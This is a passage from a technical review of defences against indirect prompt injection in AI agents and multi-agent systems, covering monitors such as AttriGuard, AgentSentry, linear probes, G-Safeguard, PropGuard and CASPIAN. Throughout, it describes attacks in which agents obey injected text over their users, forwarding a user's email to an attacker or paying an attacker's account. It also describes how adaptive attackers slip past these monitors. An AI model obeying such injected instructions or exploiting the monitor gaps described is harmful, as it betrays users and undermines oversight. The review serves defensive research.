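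None of four standard types of attack succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo with any of four models. He, Zhu and colleagues excluded 62 of the 944 attack cases because the attacker only wanted the agent to write something, or the user had let content that the attacker could edit determine what the agent should do. MELON has trouble with both situations. With AttriGuard, the completion rate for harmless tasks rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama-3.3-70B. The average task took almost three times as long, 32 seconds instead of 11 with Gemini and 41 instead of 14 with Llama.

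They also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and keeps rewriting the injection. With up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases on Gemini, the attacker beat AttriGuard in 4 cases and MELON in 50. All four successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent open a certain website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, and an agent might follow that up without being told to. A payment to a stranger would be much harder to pass off as a helpful extra step.

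### When the user's own action depends on a tool

A legitimate action can depend heavily on outside content. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look up the number to make the transfer, but the user still chose Alice as the recipient.

They built 24 such cases and scored them with a method modelled on CausalArmor, a monitor that removes the user's request and each piece of outside content in turn to measure how much each one supports the action. The score is the support from the user's request minus the support from outside content, so a lower score is more suggestive of an attack. Moving the account number from the request to a tool result lowered the score in all 24 cases, by 1.18 on average when Llama did the scoring. Replacing Alice with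 an unauthorised recipient lowered it by only a further 0.53. When the threshold was set so that no authorised action triggered an alarm, this method detected 12 of 48 unauthorised actions.

AttriGuard did poorly on the same cases when the context contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its judge blocked a larger share of the unauthorised calls that reached it than of the authorised ones. But 57.5% of unauthorised calls matched the second decision exactly and so never reached the judge, compared with 29.2% of authorised calls.

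Ahad and colleagues built these cases to isolate the effect of where a value comes from, so the percentages don't estimate everyday error rates. AttriGuard did much better in their live test on 14 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, where it cut successful attacks from 17 of 70 runs to 2.

In the live test, AttriGuard blocked 13 malicious calls, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine legitimate calls, and none of those runs recovered. In the version tested, a block could also cause the software to skip the next check, and 18 of 168 sensitive calls ran unchecked for this reason.

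### AgentSentry: removing orders and keeping facts

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate the account number from the order to pay somebody else. Before each action, the software saves the state of the run and asks the model to identify any words in the tool results that are meant to control the agent. The software then deletes those words and keeps the rest, so Alice's account number would stay and the transfer to her should still go through.

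The software then compares up to four dry runs, in which the model proposes actions but nothing happens. They combine either the user's request or the audit question with either the original or the cleaned tool results. Two scores decide whether there is an immediate alarm:

S^L = P(pending action, given the request and original results) − P(pending action, given the request and cleaned results)

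S^M = P(audit action, given the audit question and original results) − P(audit action, given the audit question and cleaned results)

The audit action is the action the injected text is meant to trigger. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran each combination once, with the model set to give repeatable answers, so every probability is 0 or 1. AgentSentry raises an alarm when both scores are above zero.

In one of their examples, from AgentDojo, a user asks for a lunch appointment. The description of an existing calendar entry contains an injected instruction to read the unread email, forward it to the attacker and delete the sent message.

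| Pending action | S^L | S^M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a contact | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | No alarm |
| Create the lunch appointment | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | No alarm |
| Read the unread email | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Alarm |

S^M is 1 throughout because the injection is in the context from the start. Without the injected words, the agent would still look up the contact and create the appointment, so AgentSentry allows those actions. The agent would not read the email, so AgentSentry withholds that call and lets the agent choose again using the cleaned calendar entry. The run ends with the lunch booked and the email unread.

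In one set of 560 attacked runs, agents completed 92.3% of users' tasks with the repair, compared with 55.4% when AgentSentry ended the run at an alarm.

Another rule checks for a trend in the scores over three consecutive decisions, to catch attacks that take hold gradually. With the published settings, it can also trigger when an injection has just appeared and the pending action is harmless. This is tolerable only because the system responds by cleaning the text and continuing.

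Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested the other two methods, and got worse results for them than their developers had.

| Method and test | Model | Attack success, without and with | Harmless tasks completed, without and with | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, own test | GPT-4o | 16.1%, 0.2% | 80.4%, 68.0% | 9.3% |
| MELON, AgentSentry's test | GPT-4o | 26.2%, 1.0% | 78.4%, 56.7% | 23.7% |
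| AttriGuard, own test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9%, 0% | 57.6%, 67.4% | Not given |
| AttriGuard, AgentSentry's test | GPT-4o | 26.2%, 4.2% | 78.4%, 73.2% | 25.8% |
| AgentSentry, own test | GPT-4o | 26.2%, 0% | 78.4%, 76.3% | 2.1% |

The papers use different attacks and versions of AgentDojo, which may explain part of the gap, and researchers rarely tune a competing defence as carefully as their own. False positives also have different consequences in the two systems. A false alarm from MELON ends the run, while one from AttriGuard blocks a single call and the agent often finds another way to finish the task. AttriGuard therefore interfered with a quarter of harmless runs but lowered the task completion rate by only about five percentage points.

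AgentSentry did less well when the attack took longer to unfold. In 96 runs where the injection waited for a trigger, was stored in memory or arrived in pieces, 11 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless runs. In a separate set of attacks designed to target its weak points, it stopped 17 of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent. The two it missed presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, while AgentSentry looks for instructions.

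Harmless runs took 38 seconds on average instead of 17 and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Attacked runs took 50 seconds instead of 26.

### AgentTracer: finding the entry point afterwards

Once somebody has noticed a suspicious action, the operator needs to find out where the attack came from and what else it did. *AgentTracer* describes how to do this from the log, without reruns.

In its main example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to GitHub. Between steps of this task, text on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's access key, read the received emails, verify the GitHub account and clear its working memory. The auditor starts from the cleared memory. The calls for these actions pass little or no data to one another, so a tool that follows data from call to call would fail to link them.

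AgentTracer cuts the log down to the part between the suspicious action and the user request before it. It uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which web page, email or other result led to each call, and graphs these links. Because people rarely list every step they want in a prompt, AgentTracer judges what the user allowed by combining the request with a knowledge base of the operations that such tasks normally need. It marks calls whose action, target or conditions go beyond these. An auditor can then follow the marked calls back to the page where the injection entered. In the example, the auditor would also find the attacker's key and could revoke it.

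The tests mixed attack logs with 1,800 harmless user requests and 9,000 background tool calls. AgentTracer found the correct entry point in 94.2% of cases, and 93.6% of the steps in its reconstructed chains belonged to the attack. Cutting the log at the latest request could be a problem for stored injections, though, because it would remove the step where the text entered the agent's memory if that happened before the request.

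### Linear probes

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, which researchers call a hidden state or activation. A linear probe is a very small classifier that turns one such list into a probability:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The h values are the hidden state, and the probe learns the weights w and the offset b from labelled examples. For example, if the hidden state were three numbers, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and an offset of −1, z would be 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 1 = 1, and the probability of an attack would be 0.73. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the model already computes them, so the probe adds almost no computation.

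In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each probe reads the hidden state just before the agent starts writing its next step and predicts whether the latest tool result contains an injection. The label is the same whether or not the agent obeys the injection, so the probe detects malicious text.

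Dong and colleagues trained their probes on 8 combinations of AgentDojo tasks, attacks and system prompts, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because they chose each model's best layer by its score on the test data. Still, the probe for Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models, reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks, and a version trained only on English scored 0.940 on a Chinese translation of AgentDojo.

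The same models often followed injections that the probe could detect in their hidden states. When the probe's score is high, Dong and colleagues' software starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections. Attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B, and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B.

The probes also remained accurate when a language model repeatedly rewrote the injections, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the two models tested. But rewrites were kept if they fooled the agent, whether or not they fooled the probe. The only attack aimed at the probe was a sentence asking the agent's model not to represent the injection internally, which is a weak test of what a determined attacker could do.

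*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with six simpler defences: warnings in the prompt, repeating the user's request, marking outside text, paraphrasing it, filtering keywords and asking a language-model judge. The tests used nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without a defence, attackers hijacked between 82% and 100% of runs. The simpler defences hardly helped on the three models the paper breaks down. On Qwen3-14B, the hijack rate was slightly higher with each of the six than with no defence.

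The probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 1.00 and caught 86% to 100% of hijacked runs at a 5% false positive rate. They worked best at the point where the tool result arrives. On Qwen3-14B, recall was 97% there and 53% at the point where the model writes the tool call.

This supports probes less than it appears to, because the paper measures the simpler defences by how many attacks they stop, but the probes by how well they sort recorded runs. It doesn't give a hijack rate for an agent running with a probe. One judge's failure on small models is also little evidence about trained judges such as StepGuard, which stopped most attacks on AgentDojo.

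### What a probe may have learned

A probe can get a nearly perfect score without recognising attacks. If every attacked run in a dataset contains an extra paragraph, for instance, the probe can learn to detect long tool results instead. It will do just as well on test runs built the same way, but it will wrongly flag long harmless pages.

The comparison by Zhu, Dong and colleagues may have this problem. They trained on 80% of the recorded runs and tested on the other 20%, with the same banking tasks and types of attack in both. Every attack succeeded on three of the models, so the harmless examples for those models must have come from runs with no injection. Their probes may have learned to detect hijacking, the presence of injected text, or any other difference between the two sets of runs, and we can't tell which from the score.

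Kale and Vishwanath's classifier scored well using only text lengths and positions, which shows that the danger is real. Dong and colleagues cite a similar warning from a 2026 case study by Li and others, based on 80 agent runs. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, a probe trained on few examples did much better on its training data than on new tasks and attacks, and the gap narrowed as they added training examples.

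Testing on new tasks, attacks and languages rules out the crudest shortcuts, such as memorising a phrase, but not a shortcut that works on every attack. An injection always adds instruction-like text to a tool result, so a probe that detects any instruction would score well on AgentDojo but would also flag harmless recipes and software manuals. Testing on harmless pages full of instructions would be better. On Qwen3.5-9B, the best layer was the second of 32. Layers that early usually mostly represent the wording, so that probe may be responding more to how injections are phrased than to any judgement by the model that something is wrong.

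### Access, and applications with several agents

| Method | What the operator needs | Closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | Control of the agent's loop and extra calls to its model | Yes |
| AttriGuard | The same, plus a model to rewrite tool results | Yes |
| AgentSentry | The same control, plus the ability to save and restore a run | Yes |
| AgentTracer | A log with requests, tool records and the agent's reasoning | Only if the provider reveals the reasoning |
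| Linear probe | The model's hidden states | Not directly |

Customers of a closed model can't probe it because they don't have access to its hidden states, but the provider could. Dong and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic already have classifiers that read activations to catch harmful requests. The researchers also fed Qwen3-8B runs recorded from other models, and its probe detected injections about as well as those models' own probes did. An operator may therefore be able to monitor a closed model by passing its conversation through a small open model and probing that one, though this requires running a second model.

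None of these tests involved several agents. Zhu, Dong and colleagues write about multi-agent systems, but their experiments use one banking agent. With several agents, the rerun methods would need a rule for whether to treat another agent's message as part of the task or as outside content. Suppose the travel planner's researcher repeats an injection in its summary. If the booking agent's monitor treats the summary as part of the task, MELON's rerun removes the injection along with the task and AttriGuard's leaves it unweakened, so both would probably miss the attack. If the monitor treats the summary as outside content, it could mistake an ordinary request to reserve a room for an injection.

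## Detecting the spread of an attack from agent to agent

Suppose a hotel's page lists a new bank account for required prepayments, and the account belongs to an attacker. The travel planner's researcher copies this into its summary, as it would any other booking condition. The booking agent pays the account named in the summary, and the writer reports a confirmed reservation. Each agent did its job with the information it had, so a monitor that examines them one at a time may find nothing wrong. The evidence is the path the account number took from the page to the payment.

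Agents can also persuade each other to misbehave. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used tool injections that GPT-4o mini had resisted on its own to attack groups of agents in which some members worked for the attacker. In a chain of agents, the share that misbehaved rose from 3% at the start to 37% after three rounds of messages. In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a group of eight agents in which five answered a multiple-choice question correctly and three were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. By the end of the discussion, all eight agreed on the wrong answer. No agent stood out by then, so it was too late for a detector that looks for outliers.

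The spread of an attack from agent to agent is called a cascade. Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection caused cascades by making agents copy the injected text. The two examples above don't depend on copying, so a search for repeated instructions could miss both.

### Scoring each agent by its neighbours

SentinelAgent compares its graph of a run with known risky paths. G-Safeguard instead trains a neural network to find compromised agents in a graph. Each node is an agent, and each edge is a link along which one agent sends messages to another. After every round, the software computes one embedding for each agent's replies and one for the messages on each edge.

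A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers, using the numbers of the agents that write to it and the messages they sent. Repeating the update brings in agents two or more steps away. A last layer turns the final numbers for agent i, hᵢ, into a probability:

probability that agent i is compromised = σ(f(hᵢ))

Here f is a small learned function, and σ converts its output into a probability. The network can therefore evaluate a booking agent's reply together with the summary that prompted it. When G-Safeguard flags an agent, it cuts the agent's outgoing links, so the agent can no longer influence the others.

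Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard's detector only on GPT-4o mini conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers, but it also worked on other models and on larger groups. After training on groups of eight, it cut the share of misbehaving agents in a group of 80 from 22.8% to 2.2%. But when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes tested.

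Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, do without labelled attacks. Their network receives three embeddings for each agent: its own reply, the average of its neighbours' replies and the average across the whole application. Since the training data contain only normal runs, the software makes artificial anomalies by adding noise to some of the embeddings:

altered embedding = x + α × |x| × (a random direction of length 1)

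Here x is the original embedding and α sets the strength of the noise. The network learns to place unaltered agents close together and altered ones far away. In use, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to all the agents, so the agent least like the rest scores highest. This relies on most agents being uncompromised. Once most have accepted the attacker's answer, the one that still disagrees could get the highest score.

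*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) adds time to the graph. Each agent gets a new node in every round, linked to the agents whose messages it has just read. An autoencoder, like the one in LumiMAS, reconstructs both the replies and the links. GUARDIAN removes the agent with the largest reconstruction error from later rounds and continues training on what remains. It needs no labelled attacks either, and it covers invented facts that spread between agents as well as deliberate attacks. However, if it misses an attacker early on, it may learn to treat the attacker's messages as normal.

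Training a detector on labeled attacks helps a great deal when new attacks resemble the ones in the training data. In Miao and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o mini, G-Safeguard, which uses labels, had AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00, while BlindGuard, which doesn't, had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.94. But when they trained G-Safeguard on agents with malicious prompts and tested it on agents with poisoned memories, its AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard's was between 0.73 and 0.79.

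These tests also relied on the number of compromised agents, which no operator would know. Every run had exactly three, and the software flagged the three agents with the highest scores. In a harmless run, the same rule would isolate three healthy agents.

### A quiz with traitors

Wang and colleagues designed the test that most of this work uses. A group of agents answers the same question, often from a multiple-choice quiz, and exchanges messages for three rounds. Some agents have system prompts with instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The papers call this prompt injection, but an attacker who controls an agent's system prompt is in a much stronger position than one who has hidden a sentence in a web page. Versions of the test with malicious tool results or false memories are closer to indirect injection.

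Agents that all answer the same question should give similar replies, so one that disagrees is easy to spot. Differences are harder to interpret in an application such as a travel planner, where the researcher and writer agents produce different kinds of text in every harmless run. Wang and colleagues tested agents with different roles and correctly identified more than 80% of attackers, but those agents were still answering quiz questions.

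The attack success rate in these tests is the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly, so it includes ordinary mistakes. On one set of common-sense questions, 29% of GPT-4o mini agents in a chain were already wrong at the start. After three rounds, the rate was 46% without a defence and 28% with G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard therefore stopped the spread almost completely, although an attack success rate of 28% looks like a poor result by itself.

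### INFA-Guard: attackers and the agents they infect

Agents that an attacker has already persuaded can keep misbehaving after the attacker is cut off. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes attacking agents, which the attacker compromises directly, from infected agents, which misbehave only after reading other agents' messages. In one experiment, the attacking agents were active for a single round. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defence dealt only with attacking agents than when it also dealt with infected ones.

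INFA-Guard gives its graph network the embedding of each agent's latest reply, the change since the previous round and the average over all rounds. The change is useful because an agent's embedding should shift suddenly when the agent becomes infected. The network then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

An infection has to come from somewhere, so the training process penalises the network for reporting an infected agent with only healthy neighbours:

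penalty = P × (1 − A)² × (1 − I)²

P is the agent's own probability of infection. A and I are the highest probabilities of attack and infection among its neighbours. If P is 0.8 and both A and I are 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour is probably an attacker and A is 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to 0.006. The penalty can be misleading if the infection came through a shared ledger that the graph leaves out.

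INFA-Guard repairs the application by replacing each attacking agent with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker. The copy has the same role, memory and tools as the original. INFA-Guard also uses a language model to remove malicious content from the infected agents' replies. Copying works well when all the agents do the same job, but in a travel planner, replacing the researcher with a second writer would leave no agent to read hotel pages.

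With GPT-4o mini agents in randomly linked groups, tool attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. For memory attacks, the figures were 38.3%, 18.0% and 6.1%. INFA-Guard needs labels for both kinds of compromised agent and must observe at least one round before it can act.

### PropGuard: repairing the source and replaying the run

PropGuard tries to find where an attack began. Like GUARDIAN, it builds a graph with a separate node for each agent in every round. It keeps two versions of this graph, one with only the agents' replies and one that also includes the messages they received, their memories and their tool results. A small network scores the replies and picks the three most suspicious nodes as starting points.

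From each starting point, a language model with 4 billion parameters, called the inspector, explores the fuller graph. At each step it either adds a neighbouring node to the suspicious set or stops. Yan and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on simulated attacks whose true spread they knew:

reward = λ₁ × F1 + λ₂ × Σ(p − γ)

F1 measures how well the chosen nodes match the truly malicious ones. For each chosen node, the sum adds the node's initial risk score p and subtracts a fixed penalty γ, so choosing low-risk nodes lowers the inspector's reward. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms.

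GPT-4o mini then decides which of the chosen nodes are harmful and whether the cause was a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. PropGuard treats a harmful node as a source if no other harmful node leads to it. It repairs the sources, for example by cleaning a memory or fetching a tool result again, then reruns every later step that depended on them.

In one memory attack, the inspector started from three honest agents that the attackers had misled. It traced their messages back to every attacker, and also to one innocent agent. After the repair and rerun, the group gave the correct answer.

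The table shows attack success in Yan and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini agents in randomly linked groups.

| Defence | Labelled attacks needed? | Malicious prompts, common-sense quiz | Tool attacks | Memory attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| GUARDIAN | No | 31.0% | 22.3% | 17.7% |
| G-Safeguard | Yes | 27.3% | 25.3% | 18.3% |
| INFA-Guard | Yes | 28.7% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
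| PropGuard | Yes | 18.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

In this test, 17.7% of tool attacks succeeded against INFA-Guard, compared with 2.1% in its developers' own test, even though fewer attacks succeeded here without a defence. The ranking may therefore be more reliable than the exact figures, though PropGuard's own developers produced it.

The fuller graph accounts for much of PropGuard's success. Without it, the success rate of tool attacks rose from 7.3% to 23.0%. Repairing the source also preserved more of the group's work than cutting links. When PropGuard cut links instead, the success rate of tool attacks rose from 7.3% to 10.3%, and the share of tasks in which most agents resisted the attack fell from 96.7% to 86.7%.

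In these tests, PropGuard acted after the agents had finished all three rounds, which is soon enough to correct an answer but too late to recover a payment an agent has already made.

### CASPIAN: influence over four channels

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a cascade in the pattern of influence among all the agents, instead of scoring each agent separately. Its monitor needs no training on attacks or on normal runs. It estimates how much each agent influences each of the others over four channels.

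| Channel | What CASPIAN records | Example in the travel planner |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | What one agent writes to another | The researcher's summary |
| Memory | What agents write to memory, read and reuse | A hotel entry in the shared ledger |
| Tools | Calls, arguments and results | A file that one agent saves and another opens |
| Execution | Running time, token use, errors and completion | A booking step that suddenly takes much longer |

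For each pair of agents and each channel, the quantity to estimate is:

influence of i on j = I(u ; v | h)

Here u is agent i's current activity in the channel, v is agent j's current behaviour, and h summarises agent j's earlier behaviour there. The expression is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much u helps predict v once h is known.

The software approximates this in two steps. It first predicts agent j's behaviour from j's own history and subtracts the prediction from what j did. It then measures how closely the remainder depends on agent i's activity. If the booking agent emails a confirmation after every reservation, the software can predict the next confirmation from that agent's history and does not attribute it to the researcher. If the booking agent starts to prepay just after the researcher's summary mentions prepayment, the software's estimate of the researcher's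 influence rises. The software updates the history only after it has scored the turn, so that new behaviour is not used to predict itself.

Each estimate uses running statistics on short lists of numbers and needs no extra language model calls. In the tests, CASPIAN added 84 to 287 milliseconds per turn, less than 1% of the running time.

### The influence matrix

The estimates for each channel form a square matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is agent i's estimated influence on agent j. CASPIAN combines the four matrices into one. It then divides each entry by the square root of the product of agent i's total outgoing influence and agent j's total incoming influence, so that the busiest agents do not dominate.

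CASPIAN summarises the matrix by its two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂. The matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and each singular value measures the strength of one pattern. In each pattern, one set of agents influences another in fixed proportions. If an orchestrator influences every other agent and they influence no one, there is only one pattern and λ₂ is zero. If the researcher agent also begins to steer the booking agent directly, a second pattern appears and λ₂ rises.

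Venkatesh and colleagues interpret a λ₂ that catches up with λ₁ as a sign that the agents have become coupled, so that influence keeps circulating instead of dying out. Ordinary teamwork can also raise the amount of influence, but in their harmless runs the gap between the two values stayed wide. They measure these changes as follows:

amplification = (λ₁ + λ₂ now) / (λ₁ + λ₂ one turn earlier)

gap = 1 − λ₂ / λ₁

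A watch signal comes on when amplification is above 1, the gap has narrowed and λ₁ has risen. The table gives invented values for two consecutive turns.

| | Earlier turn | Current turn |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| λ₂ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| λ₁ + λ₂ | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| λ₂ / λ₁ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Amplification is 1.8 / 1.3 = 1.38, the gap has fallen by 0.2 and λ₁ has risen, so the watch signal comes on.

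### From a watch signal to an alarm

A burst of legitimate work could also produce a watch signal, so CASPIAN requires more evidence before it declares an immediate cascade. It must detect a strong route through the agents, plus either an abrupt change in the pattern or a spread across channels.

Venkatesh and colleagues call an abrupt change a phase shift, and a change qualifies if the relative change in λ₂ / λ₁ is larger than the fall in the gap. In the example, the ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.5, a relative change of 0.67, while the gap fell by only 0.2.

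An entropy score between 0 and 1 measures the spread of influence across channels, with a threshold of 0.5. Influence split evenly between two channels scores exactly 0.5. If 90% of the influence flows through messages and 10% through memory, the score is 0.23.

For the route, CASPIAN finds the path whose weakest link is strongest, and compares that link with an average of all the links in which strong ones count for more:

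weighted average = (sum of the squared link strengths) / (sum of the link strengths)

In a separate invented example, the link strengths are 0.60 from researcher to booking agent, 0.55 from booking agent to writer, and 0.10 from researcher to writer. Their weighted average is 0.54. The path through all three agents passes because its weakest link, at 0.55, is above that average. If the link from booking agent to writer were only 0.40, the average would drop to 0.48 and the path would fail.

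The two-turn example therefore still lacks a strong route. If the route test fails, CASPIAN waits for 1 / gap turns, rounded up, starting with the turn that raised the watch signal. It declares a gradual cascade if the watch signal is on for at least half of those turns and they include a phase shift or a spread across channels. With a gap of 0.2, the wait is five turns, and the watch signal must be on for at least three of them. With the example's gap of 0.5, the wait is two turns. The first turn has both a watch signal and a phase shift, which is enough to meet the conditions, so CASPIAN would confirm the cascade one turn later whatever the agents did next.

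The published formulas are loose in other ways too. Because λ₂ is never larger than λ₁, a narrowing gap almost always counts as a phase shift, so the spread across channels should almost never affect the result. Yet in the tests, raising the channel threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced early detection from 75.2% to 71.0%. The definition of the route test does not rule out counting a single link as a path, and if one counted, the test would always pass. If the normalisation totals are the matrix's own row and column sums, λ₁ is always almost exactly 1 and cannot rise as the watch rule requires. The software that produced the results presumably differs from the paper on some of these points.

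### Tests on TAMAS and ACIArena

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on two collections of attacks on multi-agent applications. One of these, *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), has 300 attack tasks and 100 harmless ones, for applications in education, law, finance, healthcare and news that have four agents each. The attack tasks cover six types of attack, with 50 tasks for each. Three types are direct injection, indirect injection and impersonation, in which the request falsely claims to come from somebody in authority. The other three start with agents that are already compromised, because their system prompts have been changed so that one agent produces nonsense, several conspire or two contradict each other.

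The second collection, *ACIArena* (2026), focuses on injections that spread from agent to agent. The tests used 69 of its harmless maths and coding tasks and 258 combinations of those tasks with attacks. Some of the attacks try to extract names or access keys, while others disrupt the application or hijack its answers.

Together, the two collections had 727 scenarios, including 558 attacks. Venkatesh and colleagues ran each scenario on four multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate, for a total of 2,908 runs. The agents used GPT-5.4. The table shows the results on AutoGen, where CASPIAN did best. Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier that screens individual messages.

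| Detector | Recall at a 5% false positive rate | Caught within five turns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 0.868 | 79.2% | 0.942 |
| Language-model judge, full trace | 0.713 | Not applicable | 0.811 |
| BlindGuard | 0.645 | 52.1% | 0.815 |
| GUARDIAN | 0.632 | 49.8% | 0.818 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.616 | 48.2% | 0.802 |
| Language-model judge, ten turns | 0.612 | 44.1% | 0.763 |
| Language-model judge, one turn | 0.412 | 21.5% | 0.694 |
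| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.284 | 19.8% | 0.618 |

The judges improved as they read more of the run, which is consistent with the evidence being spread over several agents and turns. CASPIAN's lead over the other graph detectors seems to depend on its use of channels besides messages. Across all four frameworks, its recall was 0.790 with every channel and 0.612 with messages alone, about the same as BlindGuard and G-Safeguard. Ignoring each agent's own history lowered CASPIAN's recall to 0.603.

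The first two columns of figures measure different things. To calculate recall, Venkatesh and colleagues gave each run a single score, the strongest evidence of spread at any point in it, and set the threshold afterwards. The share caught within five turns comes from the live alarm, for which the paper reports no false positive rate. An operator therefore can't tell how many false alarms would come with catching 79% of attacks early. The 5% threshold is also imprecise, because each framework had only 169 harmless runs, 5% of which is about eight.

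CASPIAN did less well on MetaGPT, where recall was between 0.72 and 0.78 depending on the type of attack. The results for LLM Debate are inconsistent, because the comparison with other detectors gives an average recall of 0.842, but the highest recall for any type of attack is 0.761, and the average cannot be higher than that.

The detection scores also appear to count every attacked run as a positive, even if the attack failed. The gap narrowed but recovered within a few turns when an attack failed, and stayed narrow when it succeeded. Recall on successful attacks alone may therefore be higher, but the paper does not report it.

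### Naming the agents responsible

When CASPIAN raises an alarm, it uses the stored matrices to name three agents. The origin had the most outgoing influence when the watch signal first came on. The amplifier sends out the most influence relative to what it receives. The bridge has the largest product of incoming and outgoing influence.

On TAMAS with AutoGen, CASPIAN correctly identified the origin in 86.0% of successful cascades, the amplifier in 80.7%, the bridge in 73.4%, and all three in 50.9%. On ACIArena with LLM Debate, the weakest combination reported, the corresponding figures were 72.8%, 68.9%, 65.0% and 32.6%. Bridges are harder to identify because any well-connected agent looks like one. An orchestrator, for example, sends and receives many messages in every run, whether or not it has passed on an attack.

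Venkatesh and colleagues call the influence they measure "causal", but define it as predictive information in the recorded run. Unlike MELON and AttriGuard, CASPIAN does not rerun an agent on altered input. Suppose a poisoned entry from outside the application reaches the planner's ledger, and the researcher reads it one turn before the booking agent does. The researcher's behaviour would then help predict the booking agent's, even if the two never communicated about the entry, and CASPIAN could identify the researcher as the origin. An operator who isolated the researcher on that evidence would leave the poisoned entry in the ledger.

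## How far the reported detection rates can be trusted

CASPIAN was tested on 727 scenarios, 558 of which were attacks. Half of the runs in LumiMAS's test sets contained a failure, and 45% of the runs in DriftNet's test set were hijacked. Researchers need many attacks to measure recall, but the operator of a travel planner would hope to see very few. As attacks become rarer, so do real alarms, but false alarms continue at the same rate, so a larger share of the alarms is false.

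### When attacks are rare

Suppose that attackers target 1 run in 100. This base rate is an assumption, not a measurement. The share of alarms that are real is then:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Solomon and colleagues report a recall of 0.842 and a false positive rate of 0.238 for LumiMAS's combined detector on direct injection. If 1% of runs were attacks, then in 10,000 runs the detector would flag about 84 of the 100 attacks and 2,356 of the 9,900 harmless runs. Only about 3% of its 2,440 alarms would be real. The table shows the same calculation for LumiMAS on indirect injection and for DriftNet, using the 1.5% of ordinary harmless runs that DriftNet flagged as its false positive rate.

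| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real, 1% attacked | Share real in the published test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS, direct injection | 0.842 | 0.238 | 84 | 2,356 | 3% | 78% |
| LumiMAS, indirect injection | 0.942 | 0.060 | 94 | 594 | 14% | 94% |
| DriftNet | 0.985 | 0.015 | 98 | 149 | 40% | 98% |

At this base rate, the false positive rate matters much more than recall. If LumiMAS caught every indirect injection, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only from 13.7% to 14.4%. Halving its false positive rate instead would raise that share to 24%.

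DriftNet's 40% is also a rough figure. Pinjari and Saint-Germain counted eight false alarms in 525 ordinary harmless runs, so the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 3%, which would put the share of alarms that are real between about 25% and 55%. Those runs also came from the same generator as the training data and have the shortcuts already described.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a similar calculation for a classifier of single prompts that had an F1 above 0.98 on its own test data. Its precision was 0.893 when 1 input in 10 was an injection, but 0.070 when 1 in 1,000 was.

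The realistic base rate depends on the application. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly one web page in 124,000, so an agent that read ten random pages per run would encounter an injection about once every 12,400 runs, and most of those injections would not be malicious. But agents don't read random pages, and an attacker targeting a particular company can send its agents any number of emails. If 1 run in 1,000 were attacked, about 6% of DriftNet's alarms would be real.

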